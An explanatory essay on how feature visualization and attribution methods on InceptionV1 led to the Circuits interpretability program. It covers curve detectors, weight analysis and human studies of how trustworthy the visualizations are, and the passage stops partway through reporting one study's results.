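# How feature visualization became the foundation of the circuits program

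## What could feature visualization and attribution show by 2019, and what could they not?

Feature visualization is a method for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to by generating an image, step by step, that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. Researchers at Google developed it on image classifiers from 2015 on and published their main articles about it in the online journal Distill between 2017 and 2019. In 2020 several of them, by then at OpenAI, started a series of articles in Distill called the Circuits thread, which aimed to work out the algorithms inside a classifier from the weights of the connections between its parts. The thread is an early landmark of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute. It took many of its tools from the earlier articles and studied the same network.

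### The network

An image classifier takes an image's pixels and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "fireboat". Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the classifier discussed here, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They trained it on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, and it won that year's ImageNet classification contest. A single copy of the network, given one view of each image, left the right label out of its top five guesses about 10% of the time. The winning entry combined the predictions of seven copies on many crops of each image, which reduced this rate to 6.67%.

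The network has 22 layers with adjustable parameters. It starts with a few ordinary layers, followed by nine larger blocks, which the Distill articles treat as layers and call mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b. Each block contains several hundred neurons. A neuron (also called a "unit" or "channel") is a learned detector that the network applies at every position of a grid over the image. Its output at each position is called its activation. In the published design, mixed3b has 480 neurons and a grid of 28 by 28 positions, so one photograph produces 376,320 activations in that layer. The name 4e:55 means neuron 55 of layer mixed4e.

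A neuron works out its activation from the activations in a small patch of the layer before it. It multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and replaces a negative total by zero:

h = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are the earlier activations, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. As Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zoom In*, the opening essay of the Circuits thread, a positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that bring the scores closer to the labels. Nobody decides what 4e:55 should detect, so anyone who wants to know has to investigate.

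### Making a picture of a neuron

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues used optimization to find the input x that maximizes a neuron's activation h(x), among all inputs of a fixed overall size. They started from random pixels and repeatedly moved the input in the direction that raised the activation. Their networks were small, and their images were handwritten digits and patches of 12 by 12 pixels. To their surprise, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, although h(x) was not guaranteed to have a single peak.

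Six years later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) did something similar with large classifiers in *Inceptionism*. They started from noise and gradually changed the image to raise the classifier's score for "banana". This worked badly until they also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in photographs. In the same post, they altered photographs to exaggerate whatever a chosen layer of the network detected in them. The strange pictures this produced became popular under the name DeepDream.

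*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) presented the full method. It keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, the reverse of training. The process starts by feeding random noise to the network and measuring the chosen neuron's activation. The next step is to compute the gradient, which gives how fast the activation would rise with a small increase in each pixel value. All the pixels are then changed slightly in that direction, and the steps are repeated on the new image. The target can be a neuron at one position, a neuron at all positions at once (the choice for most of the article's images), a whole layer or the score of a class. For classes, optimizing the raw score produced better images than optimizing the probability that the network derives from it. One explanation is that the easiest way to make a class more probable is often to remove evidence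 for other classes.

The method fails in this simple form because it produces an image full of fine-grained, meaningless patterns to which the neuron responds very strongly. Carefully tuning the step size does not help. "Feature Visualization" closely relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Part of the cause seems to be the operations that shrink the grid from layer to layer, since they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The paper does not fully explain the rest.

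Most earlier work on the method tried to reduce this noise. Some researchers penalized differences between neighbouring pixels or blurred the image at each step, which also weakens legitimate edges. Others searched only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, could generate. This produces the most lifelike pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the classifier and what came from the second network. The 2017 article relies mainly on two other techniques.

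The first is random transformation, in which the program slightly shifts, scales and rotates the image before each step. This disrupts patterns that excite the neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place, but an ear is still recognizable after a shift of a few pixels.

The second device is a change of coordinates. Pixel values are awkward coordinates for natural images because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. *Feature Visualization* instead describes the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies (its Fourier transform), rescaled so that every frequency carries equal energy. It also removes the correlations between colours, using statistics from the training images. A gradient step in this "decorrelated" space produces less fine-grained noise than a step in pixel space. The change does not move the peaks of the activation, but it alters the route the optimization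 takes, and so possibly which peak it reaches. The paper leaves open whether the change does more than speed up the optimization. Ordinary optimization kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was merely slow. Yet with all other remedies switched off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce the noise.

The published settings were 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimization algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program

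- padded the image by 16 pixels;
- shifted it by up to 16 pixels;
- scaled it by a random factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05;
- rotated it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
- shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding.

The authors used this to make a picture for every neuron in the main layers of InceptionV1. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of the article, lists what appears in successive layers: edges, then textures, patterns, parts of objects and finally objects. The code grew into Lucid, an open-source library that Google released in March 2018 with notebooks that could run in a browser. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Lucid's repository as archived and last changed in February 2023.

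### Why not just look at photographs?

A much easier way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run the dataset through the network and collect the photographs that activate it most, called its dataset examples. The 2017 article's main objection is that these photographs don't separate what activates the neuron from what happens to appear alongside it. If a neuron's top photographs all show people lifting dumbbells, the neuron might respond to the dumbbell, the arm or both. An optimized image starts from noise, and things appear in it because they raise the activation. When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized for "dumbbell" in 2015, the dumbbells appeared with a muscular arm attached. They concluded that the network had failed to separate the dumbbell from the arm that usually holds it, which photographs of people lifting dumbbells could not have shown.

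The argument is sound but limited, and later experiments tested how far the pictures themselves can be trusted. The authors also acknowledge that photographs have the advantage of showing variety, including things that activate a neuron only moderately, while optimization tends to produce one extreme example.

To get variety out of optimization, the authors produced several images at once and rewarded them for differing. For each image they computed a table G, the Gram matrix, whose entry for neurons i and j is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their activations:

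G(i, j) = Σ a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y)

An entry in the table is large when its two neurons fire strongly in the same places, so the table captures an image's texture more than its layout. The diversity term is the negative of the sum of cosine similarities between the tables for every pair of images. The program maximizes this term together with the activation.

Neuron 4a:143 is an example of how diverse pictures can help. Its ordinary picture has eyes and downward curves, which suggest the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse pictures have no eyes, and one has upward curves, so fur texture is the better interpretation. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

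The diverse pictures for neuron 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars, with no single interpretation that fit them better. The diversity term can add irrelevant things to an image, such as stray eyes, so the cars could have been an artefact. But "Feature Visualization" also set photographs beside the pictures, and three years later "Zoom In" still described the neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. "Zoom In" also rejected the idea that the neuron responds to some subtle property that cats and cars share, since the pictures contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets.

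Such neurons were later called "polysemantic". The 2017 article concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. One alternative is a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. Feature visualization works just as well on directions. For instance, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a picture of a black and white mosaic. But a layer has infinitely many directions. Random ones often looked meaningful to the researchers, though less often than single neurons did, and they had almost no clue how to choose good ones.

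### From a catalogue of neurons to a single decision

Pictures of every neuron do not show which ones mattered when the network labelled a particular photograph. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 post on Google's research blog, Olah and Satyanarayan wrote that this information was missing from the previous year's work. The Distill article of the same title, by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), combined the pictures with other techniques to supply it.

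A layer's activations for one photograph form a block of numbers, with two dimensions for position in the image and a third for the neuron. The article describes several ways to divide this block. A *semantic dictionary* takes one position, sorts the neurons by how strongly they fire there, and shows the feature visualization for each, so the reader sees a floppy ear instead of "neuron 538 fired a little". The article uses pictures rather than verbal labels because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear neurons, which seem to differ in the droop, length and surroundings of the ear. An *activation grid* treats all the activations at one position as a single direction and makes one picture of them. Repeating this for every position produces a mosaic of what the layer detects across the photograph.

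*Neuron groups* reduce the number of values a person has to interpret. Layer mixed4d has 528 neurons at 196 positions, which makes 103,488 activations. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates this table with a few components, each consisting of a set of neurons and a map of where in the image they fire together. Six components take only 4,344 numbers. The method allows no negative numbers, which suits activations because they are never negative, and in the researchers' experience this also makes the groups easier to interpret. The groups apply to only one photograph, so each new photograph needs its own factorization.

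All of this shows what fired. To estimate what difference it made, the article uses attribution, a family of methods that divide the credit for an output among the things that led to it. Its version is simple. The attribution of a neuron is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation:

attribution of neuron i = a_i × ∂y/∂a_i

Suppose that in one photograph a floppy-ear neuron has activation 4 and a whisker neuron has activation 5. Both affect the "Labrador retriever" score only through one neuron in between, and the score is y = max(0, ear − 0.4 × whisker − 1), which here equals 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. The gradient is 1 for the ear neuron and −0.4 for the whisker neuron. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives attributions of 4 × 1 = 4 and 5 × (−0.4) = −2, so the ear neuron matters more even though the whisker neuron fires more strongly.

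In a second photograph, the ear neuron has activation 2 and the whisker neuron again has activation 5. The total inside the brackets is −1, so y is 0, and a slight change in either neuron leaves it at 0. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so are both attributions. Yet the whisker neuron lowered the score, which would have been 1 without the whiskers. The method missed this because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

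"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) cites work that found many attribution methods unreliable, and it raises the possibility that the whole idea is flawed where inputs interact. It defends using attribution between hidden layers and the output for two reasons. The relation between adjacent layers is close to linear, and in the authors' experience, attribution from high-level neurons to the output had been much more consistent than attribution from pixels. The paper reports no measurements for the second reason. It could offer plausible explanations of single images, such as one in which a floppy-ear neuron raises the score for "Labrador retriever".

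### A million images at once

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) looked at a network's activations across a whole dataset instead of a single photograph. They ran a million ImageNet images through InceptionV1 and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. They then used UMAP, a program that reduces many dimensions to two, to arrange the activations on a plane with similar ones close together. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and made a picture of each average. They used attribution to label each cell with the class it most supports. The resulting "activation atlas" has regions for fur, water, text, fruit and other things. The region supporting "great white shark" contained something that looked like the stitching on a baseball, which suggested that adding a baseball to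 an image could push the network toward that label. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale did change the label to "great white shark". The researchers tried ten patches of this kind on 1,000 images each, and the label changed to the intended class in about two cases out of five. They note that patches optimized by a computer work far more reliably, but people designed these ones from what they saw in the atlas, which is decent evidence that the pictures contained real information about the network.

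### The missing weights

The atlas article also acknowledges that its method loses information. A couple of hundred neurons can combine in a vast number of ways, and an atlas shows the combinations that occurred in the sample but not how they are put together. The other tools had similar limits. Dictionaries, grids, groups and attributions all describe a given image. Feature visualization does not depend on a given image, but it treats everything between the pixels and the neuron as a single block. It can reveal that 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, but not which neurons in mixed4d feed it or with what weights.

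*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* came closest with its layer-to-layer attribution, which let a reader click on a neuron and see which earlier neurons had contributed most to it. Those contributions still changed with the photograph. In the Labrador example, the attributions go from 4 and −2 to both zero, while the weights stay at 1 and −0.4.

Researchers had already tried to picture neurons from their weights. Erhan and colleagues discussed a 2008 technique that draws a second-layer neuron as a weighted sum of the first-layer patterns to which it connects most strongly. They objected that it ignores the weaker connections and the non-linear step between layers, and that nobody knew how many connections to keep. First-layer weights are easy to display because they attach directly to colours, but few people looked at individual weights in other layers. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues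 wrote in *Visualizing Weights* (2021), a later article in the Circuits thread, that to the best of their knowledge nobody before the circuits project had matched the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

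## How did the work move from activations to weights, and who moved it?

Mathematically, the step from attribution to weights is small. The 2018 interfaces measured a neuron's attribution as its activation times the gradient of some later quantity. Suppose this quantity is the total that a neuron in the very next layer computes, just before it replaces negative values by zero:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

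A small increase in a₁ raises z by w₁ times as much, so the gradient is simply the weight:

attribution of neuron i = a_i × w_i

Only the activation depends on the image. Without it, what remains is the weight, which is the same for every image.

In the Labrador example, both neurons had an attribution of zero for the second photograph because the final step cut the output off at zero. Stopping at z makes the effect of the whiskers visible again. The ear neuron contributes 2 × 1 = 2, the whisker neuron contributes 5 × (−0.4) = −2, and the constant contributes −1, for a total of −1.

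In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and his co-authors had already singled out attribution between adjacent layers as "on firm grounding". Two years later Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) used the formula in this form in *Curve Detectors*. To find out why a photograph excited a neuron in mixed3b, they multiplied each activation in mixed3a by its weight. They needed the activations because they were asking about particular photographs. To learn how the neuron works in general, a researcher can start from the weights alone, but these don't show how often each earlier neuron fires, and a large weight from a neuron that rarely fires makes little difference.

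### Who did what

The notes on author contributions at the end of the Distill articles show how the work passed from person to person. Alexander Mordvintsev started it in 2015, when he built demonstrations that combined feature visualizations, activations and dimensionality reduction. According to the notes to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, many of that article's ideas began with him. Chris Olah generalized them in early 2017 and added attribution. Mordvintsev, Olah and Ludwig Schubert wrote most of Lucid.

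In 2018, Olah first tried to explain neurons by their weights, and he wrote several tools to do it. Gabriel Goh extended this work by describing the mechanisms behind several neurons and finding the first "motif", a wiring pattern that recurs across a network. In Goh's motif, negative weights make a neuron more specialized. Nick Cammarata then traced much larger and deeper circuits, greatly increased the number of neurons the group could explain, and connected the work to systems biology, where researchers already studied motifs in the networks of living cells. Schubert analysed a family of neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse texture. He, Cammarata, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter also built the software that the research ran on. This is the team's own account, published with "Zoom In".

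Much of this happened around the time Olah moved from Google to OpenAI. He was still at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, when "Building Blocks" came out on 6 March 2018. Exactly a year later, Carter, a Google software engineer, announced *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a collaboration with "colleagues at OpenAI". Two of those colleagues were Olah and Schubert, who signed OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* and thanked Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson as their co-authors at Google. Olah had therefore moved at some point during that year, and his first work on weights dates from around the time he moved. He presented the ideas behind the Circuits thread in a keynote at VISxAI 2019, a workshop on visualization and AI, and "Zoom In" followed on 10 March 2020.

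"Zoom In" lists six authors, all affiliated with OpenAI. Olah, Schubert and Carter had worked on the Google articles, but Cammarata, Goh and Petrov had not co-written any of them. Mordvintsev did not move to OpenAI, although "Zoom In" acknowledges a debt to him for all its work on InceptionV1. Armstrong, Johnson, Arvind Satyanarayan and Katherine Ye, who had all co-written one of the earlier articles, did not move either. Olah's slides for a computer vision conference, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), list these five as "friends at other orgs". The slides also list Carter there, only months after he appeared as an OpenAI author.

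The OpenAI group, which called itself the Clarity team, worked unusually openly. Anyone could join its channel on Distill's Slack and discuss unfinished work. The channel had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* appeared in 2020, and more than 600 when its sequel, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), appeared in January 2021. Most members were not active. In his 2020 slides, Olah counted about 20 active participants, and about ten researchers at several institutions with their own circuits projects. OpenAI also ran a public website, OpenAI Microscope, where visitors could look up a neuron's feature visualization and dataset examples within seconds.

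Olah later left to co-found the AI company Anthropic. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) described him as its interpretability research lead.

### Names for the neurons

Olah said in his slides that, beyond the first layer, researchers have to understand the neurons before they can understand the weights. For example, the weight from neuron 89 of one layer to neuron 345 of another is just a number until someone knows what the two neurons detect.

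The team compared this to reverse-engineering a computer program when only the compiled machine code survives. The code moves values between numbered storage slots, and an engineer comes to understand it by gradually giving the slots names such as "is_curve" or "is_wheel". *Visualizing Weights*, which grew out of a document Olah wrote to explain the group's techniques, calls feature visualizations "automatic variable names" for neurons. Software can make one for each neuron without human effort, and a picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than "4b:409".

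Once the neurons had names, the team could adapt the 2018 interfaces to show weights, and "Visualizing Weights" explains how the old and new versions correspond. A semantic dictionary showed a photograph's strongest activations, each next to a picture of its neuron. The weight version shows a neuron's largest incoming weights, each next to a picture of the neuron it comes from. Since a neuron takes input from a small patch of the previous layer, each connection is a small grid, with one weight for each position in the patch. The team usually drew several of these grids side by side.

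The activation grid made one picture for each position in a photograph. The same idea applied to weights gives one picture for each position in a neuron's patch, showing what the incoming weights there respond to as a group. For a car-detecting neuron, the pictures showed car windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The method fails where a neuron responds to several unrelated things at the same position, because a single picture has to represent all of them.

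Weight factors adapt the idea of neuron groups by using non-negative matrix factorization to summarize a table of weights instead of a table of activations. Schubert applied it to the weights from the layer conv2d2 into six of his texture-change neurons, and two factors accounted for much of the pattern. One combined neurons for fine texture and the other combined neurons for coarse texture. This is a large simplification, but a factor can itself mix unrelated things, and the factors found for one neuron need not match those found for another, which makes it hard to assemble them into a picture of the whole network.

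The team used the picture names on a large scale in a 2020 catalogue of the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b). The catalogue grew out of Olah's resolution to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1. It sorts the neurons into families, such as curve detectors or fur detectors, and represents each neuron by its feature visualization. Clicking on a picture shows the neuron's weights to the 50 neurons it connects to most strongly in the previous layer and the 50 in the next. Readers who suspected the team of picking convenient examples could therefore check others.

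One entry is a neuron in mixed3a that detects black and white. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours. Since activations are never negative, it can fire only if its constant is positive and the colour neurons are mostly inactive. Roughly, it computes "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or …)". Working this out from the weights required knowing that the inputs were colour detectors.

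The team sorted the neurons using pictures, dataset examples and the connections themselves. They did not intend a picture to capture everything a neuron does. They also admitted that the families were partly a matter of convenience and that they had spent only a few minutes on some neurons. By mid-2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. These figures depend on the team's own judgement of what counts as understanding. A wrong name for one neuron also distorts the interpretation of every connection that neuron takes part in.

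### Skipping layers

Some of the most informative relations are between neurons that are not in adjacent layers. Many branches of InceptionV1 also contain a "bottleneck", a narrow layer that squeezes the activations into a few neurons to save computation. Bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic, so the team preferred to jump over them. It did this with *expanded weights*, which it obtained by multiplying the weights along each path between two neurons and adding up the paths:

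expanded weight from i to k = Σ_j w(i→j) × w(j→k)

In practice, the program computes a gradient through the network, replacing each non-linear step with the closest linear one. This extends the link between attribution and weights to distant layers, but ignores the steps' non-linearity.

Expanding the weights sometimes makes a neuron easier to understand. Neuron 3b:208 receives its strongest weights from five neurons in mixed3a that compare black and white with colour, but their combined effect is not immediately clear. The expanded weights from conv2d2, one layer further back, show that the combination responds to an absence of colour in the centre of the patch.

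In other cases expanded weights mislead, and *Visualizing Weights* gives boundary detectors as an example. These neurons respond to the edge of an object, and one of their cues is a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Take a simplified version with made-up numbers. Neuron A fires for fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right, and neuron B for the reverse. A neuron f, which detects fine texture on the left, has a weight of +1 to A and −1 to B. Both A and B have a weight of +1 to the boundary detector. The expanded weight from f to the boundary detector is

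(1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0

so f appears to be irrelevant. But suppose that f fires with an activation of 3 and nothing else does. A then outputs 3. B's total is −3, which it replaces by zero, so the boundary detector receives 3. In another image, with the coarse texture on the left, B would be active and any activity in f would weaken it. So f matters in both cases, in opposite ways, and the expanded weight adds the two effects together and gets nothing. In the real network this happens between conv2d2:89 and the boundary detector 3b:345.

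The article suggests several remedies, including the largest gradient that any input could produce between the two neurons, or the gradient for a particular image, which again depends on the image. Even between adjacent layers, the team mostly studied the largest weights and not the many small ones. It did not know how much of the network's behaviour depended on the small weights, and suspected that polysemantic neurons made them important.

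### The curve circuit

The most thorough test of whether anyone could read an algorithm from the weights used a family of ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves, each to a different orientation. Olah first worked out roughly how the network builds these curve detectors from lines and edges, and Cammarata supplied the details.

The first layer contains small filters for edges at particular angles. The second combines these into edge detectors that tolerate small shifts and do not depend on which side is darker. The third layer, conv2d2, combines edges into lines and very small curves. The next layer, mixed3a, has early curve detectors, and the ten neurons in mixed3b take their input mainly from these and from line detectors.

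Olah and colleagues looked at the connection between an early curve detector and a later one in mixed3b with the same orientation. The connection is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, in which the positive weights form a curve and the weights around them are slightly negative or close to zero. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence from points along an arc, where the evidence at each point is a smaller curve tangent to the arc. If the early detector's orientation is slightly different from the later one's, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the arc that the early detector lines up with better. If the two orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative.

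A plausible purpose of this inhibition is to cancel what *Curve Detectors* calls "echoes", the weak responses of curve detectors in mixed3a to curves turned by 180 degrees. The detectors in mixed3b don't have echoes. A curve turned the wrong way weakly excites the early detector of the right orientation but strongly excites the opposite detector, whose negative weights can cancel the echo.

The grids of 5 by 5 weights are also expanded weights, because a bottleneck lies between the two sets of neurons. Reading them as a description of the circuit assumes, as it did for the boundary detectors, that leaving out one non-linear step does not change the explanation.

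What makes the circuit manageable is that its weights repeat. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compared four curve detectors a quarter-turn apart with four early ones at the same angles. That makes 16 connections. If only the angle between the two neurons matters, there are just four patterns to understand, and the other 12 are rotated copies. In symbols, if T turns each detector into the next one round,

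W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b))

with the grid of weights turned by the same angle. The authors call this property equivariance and compare it to finding the same function pasted throughout a program. Across the whole curve circuit, it reduces what there is to explain by a factor of about 50. Nobody designed this into InceptionV1; the rotated copies arose in training.

The symmetry is approximate, and the researchers chose these four detectors because their weights were especially clean. Other members of a family may have exceptions that a reader would miss by studying only one. To check that they weren't imagining the families, the researchers trained a new network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design. Its accuracy was very poor because they hadn't tried to tune it, but in mixed3b it learned recognizable counterparts of the curve, boundary and fur detectors. They regarded this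 as a successful prediction, though it is modest support because they judged the resemblance by looking at pictures of the neurons.

Olah described two stronger tests in his 2020 talk that involve changing or writing weights. One was to edit a circuit and see whether the network's behaviour changed as expected. When the team removed a neuron that detects heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right.

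The other was to build the curve circuit from scratch. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of a new network based on the team's account of the algorithm, without copying them from InceptionV1. Cammarata later extended it for *Curve Circuits*. The result has hundreds of neurons in five layers and about 50,000 parameters, none of them learned from data. On drawings of curves with different radii and orientations, its curve detectors responded much like the originals. They worked less well with varied colours and textures. The trained network handles these with additional neurons, which it gradually combines with the ones for shape.

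The hand-built network is much better evidence than a convincing diagram, because a seriously wrong account of how edges become curves would probably have produced a network that could not detect curves. The test doesn't show how much the trained network also relies on the many small weights that the hand-built version omits, but the difference on colour and texture suggests that at least some of them matter.

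## How was a neuron shown to detect curves, and how far can the pictures be trusted?

In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in mixed3b detect curves, the last of which was the hand-built curve circuit. They needed a careful case because researchers disagreed about whether the neurons inside a classifier detect anything a person could name. Most accepted that early layers detect edges, but many doubted the claims about ears and faces, and suspected that networks relied mainly on texture or on patterns people cannot perceive. Curves were a convenient test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges, and a computer can draw any number of them for an experiment.

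| Argument | What the team reported | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualization | Optimizing an image for the neuron reliably produces curves | Feature visualization |
| 2. Dataset examples | Photographs that excite the neuron strongly contain curves at the expected angle | Neuroscience |
| 3. Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite it near that angle; straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly | Neuroscience |
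| 4. Joint tuning | As a photograph turns, one curve detector stops firing and the next one starts | Neuroscience |
| 5. Implementation | The incoming weights form a readable algorithm for detecting curves | Circuits |
| 6. Use | The neurons it feeds detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Circuits |
| 7. Handwritten circuit | A network with weights set by hand behaves much like the original | Circuits |

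Only the first of the seven arguments consists of an optimized picture. But the fifth and sixth depend partly on such pictures, because the team had used them to help name the neighbouring neurons, so the seven are less independent than they look. Olah and colleagues also did not rule out that the neurons respond to something besides curves, if it is rare or excites them only weakly.

### Ten neurons, and one in particular

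*Curve Detectors* reports the detailed experiments. They covered the ten neurons in the family, but much of the manual work focused on one, 3b:379.

The team first optimized several images at once, using the diversity term to push them apart, and every image still showed curves. The same method had produced cats, foxes and cars for neuron 4e:55, so this is good evidence that the curve detectors do not respond about equally to several unrelated things. As the team pointed out, these images do not show what excites the detectors weakly, so they turned to ImageNet to find out.

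Neuron 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases. Its value before negatives are set to zero averages about −200, so it is usually far from firing. The photographs that activate it most strongly contain curves like the one in its optimized picture. Curves that are too flat or slightly turned activate it more weakly, and values near zero come mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values come from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the one in the optimized picture.

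Nick Cammarata then sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. His labels matched the activations well, and images that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves. But strong activations are extremely rare. When 3b:379 fires, it usually fires weakly, and Cammarata saw no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly.

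Whether this matters depends on how much weight a weak activation deserves. The team measured each activation level's contribution to the neuron's average output:

contribution of activation a = a × p(a)

The measure multiplies each activation a by p(a), how often it occurs. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 in 10% of cases and 200 in 1% of cases. The weak activations contribute 10 × 0.10 = 1 and the strong ones contribute 200 × 0.01 = 2, twice as much despite being rarer. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the output of 3b:379. "Curve Detectors" attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That may be right, but 45% is a lot to explain that way, and we can't tell from the labels alone.

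Drawing curves gave the team more control. Some simple drawings raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles excited the neurons less than curves did, and the response grew as the team rounded the angle off, which is evidence against the idea that any shape with the right orientation would excite them. When the team rotated photographs, each neuron's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its own orientation. Together, the ten neurons cover the full circle of orientations, apart from some gaps. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill these gaps. Researchers later found more curve features there using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set.

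The drawings also showed that a barely visible change in a curve's angle or radius could move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The authors suspected that less orderly changes to the pixels would have even larger effects. "Detects curves" is a good summary of what these neurons usually do, but it does not predict their response to every curve.

### Picturing why a photograph excites a neuron

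Many of the photographs that excited 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks. As with the dumbbells and the arms, the photographs alone could not reveal whether the neuron responded to clocks or to the curves in them. The team answered this by combining attribution with feature visualization:

1. They computed the attribution of every neuron in mixed3a for the photograph: its activation times its weight to 3b:379.
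2. They took the absolute value of each attribution, so that strong inhibition counted as much as strong excitation.
3. They treated the resulting numbers as a direction in mixed3a and optimized an image for it.

The image shows the patterns that the inputs that mattered for this photograph respond to. In many photographs that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated, it revealed faint curves he had missed. He had found such curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of images. Cammarata and his coauthors concluded that 3b:379 seemed better than a person at finding curves in these cases.

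This evidence is useful but not independent. The largest weights into 3b:379 come from early curve detectors and line detectors, so an image optimized for its inputs will tend to contain curves and lines even if something else in the photograph activated those inputs. Looking for the curve in the photograph itself guards against this error.

Taking absolute values also hides whether a part of the photograph excited or inhibited the neuron. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) introduced a version that splits a photograph into excitatory and inhibitory components.

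Step 1 involves a further approximation. *Curve Detectors* treats the neuron's total as an exact sum of mixed3a activations times weights, but these are expanded weights, which leave out the non-linear step in the bottleneck between the two layers. Suppose an early neuron with activation 2 has a weight of −1 to a bottleneck neuron, which has a weight of −1 to the curve detector. The combined weight is (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the early neuron gets an attribution of 2. But if the bottleneck neuron has no other input, its total is −2, so it outputs zero and the early neuron contributes nothing to the curve detector.

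### Does an optimized picture show a cause?

According to "Zoom In", feature visualization "establishes a causal link", because everything in the image was put there to make the neuron fire more. This slightly overstates the case even for the image itself, since the diversity term and the techniques that suppress noise also shape it. The larger problem is that "causal link" can mean two things.

An optimized image can be used to support two claims about a neuron. The first is that the image makes the neuron fire, which is easy to verify by feeding the image to the network. The second is that the image shows what makes the neuron fire on ordinary photographs. Researchers usually want to know the second, but it does not follow from the first. Optimized images look unlike photographs and usually produce much higher activations than any photograph does, so a neuron could reach those activations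 in a way that never occurs in practice.

For the curve detectors, the drawings are better causal evidence than the optimized pictures, because the researchers changed one property of a drawing at a time and observed how the neurons responded. Nobody has done this for most neurons, so claims about what they detect rely more on the optimized pictures.

### Tests with people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the pictures help people predict what a neuron will do. They used InceptionV1 and the 2017 method. In the main experiment, ten participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimized images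 and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap widened to 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked neurons at random or chose ones that looked easy to interpret. This answers the suspicion that published pictures are a flattering selection.

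It is not very surprising that photographs help people predict responses to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied, fairly, that an explanation should account for responses to natural images. But their task doesn't test the causal claim. If dumbbells always appear with arms, a participant can pick the right photograph without knowing whether the dumbbell or the arm excites the neuron.

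In a follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a neuron. They covered part of each copy with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the area it hid. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the neuron more. If the neuron responds to dumbbells, for example, someone who knows this should choose the copy in which the dumbbell is visible.

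The researchers recruited 323 people online and divided them among five conditions:

- with no reference images, they were right 60% of the time;
- with nine optimized images, about 67%;
- with nine photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, between 66% and 67%.

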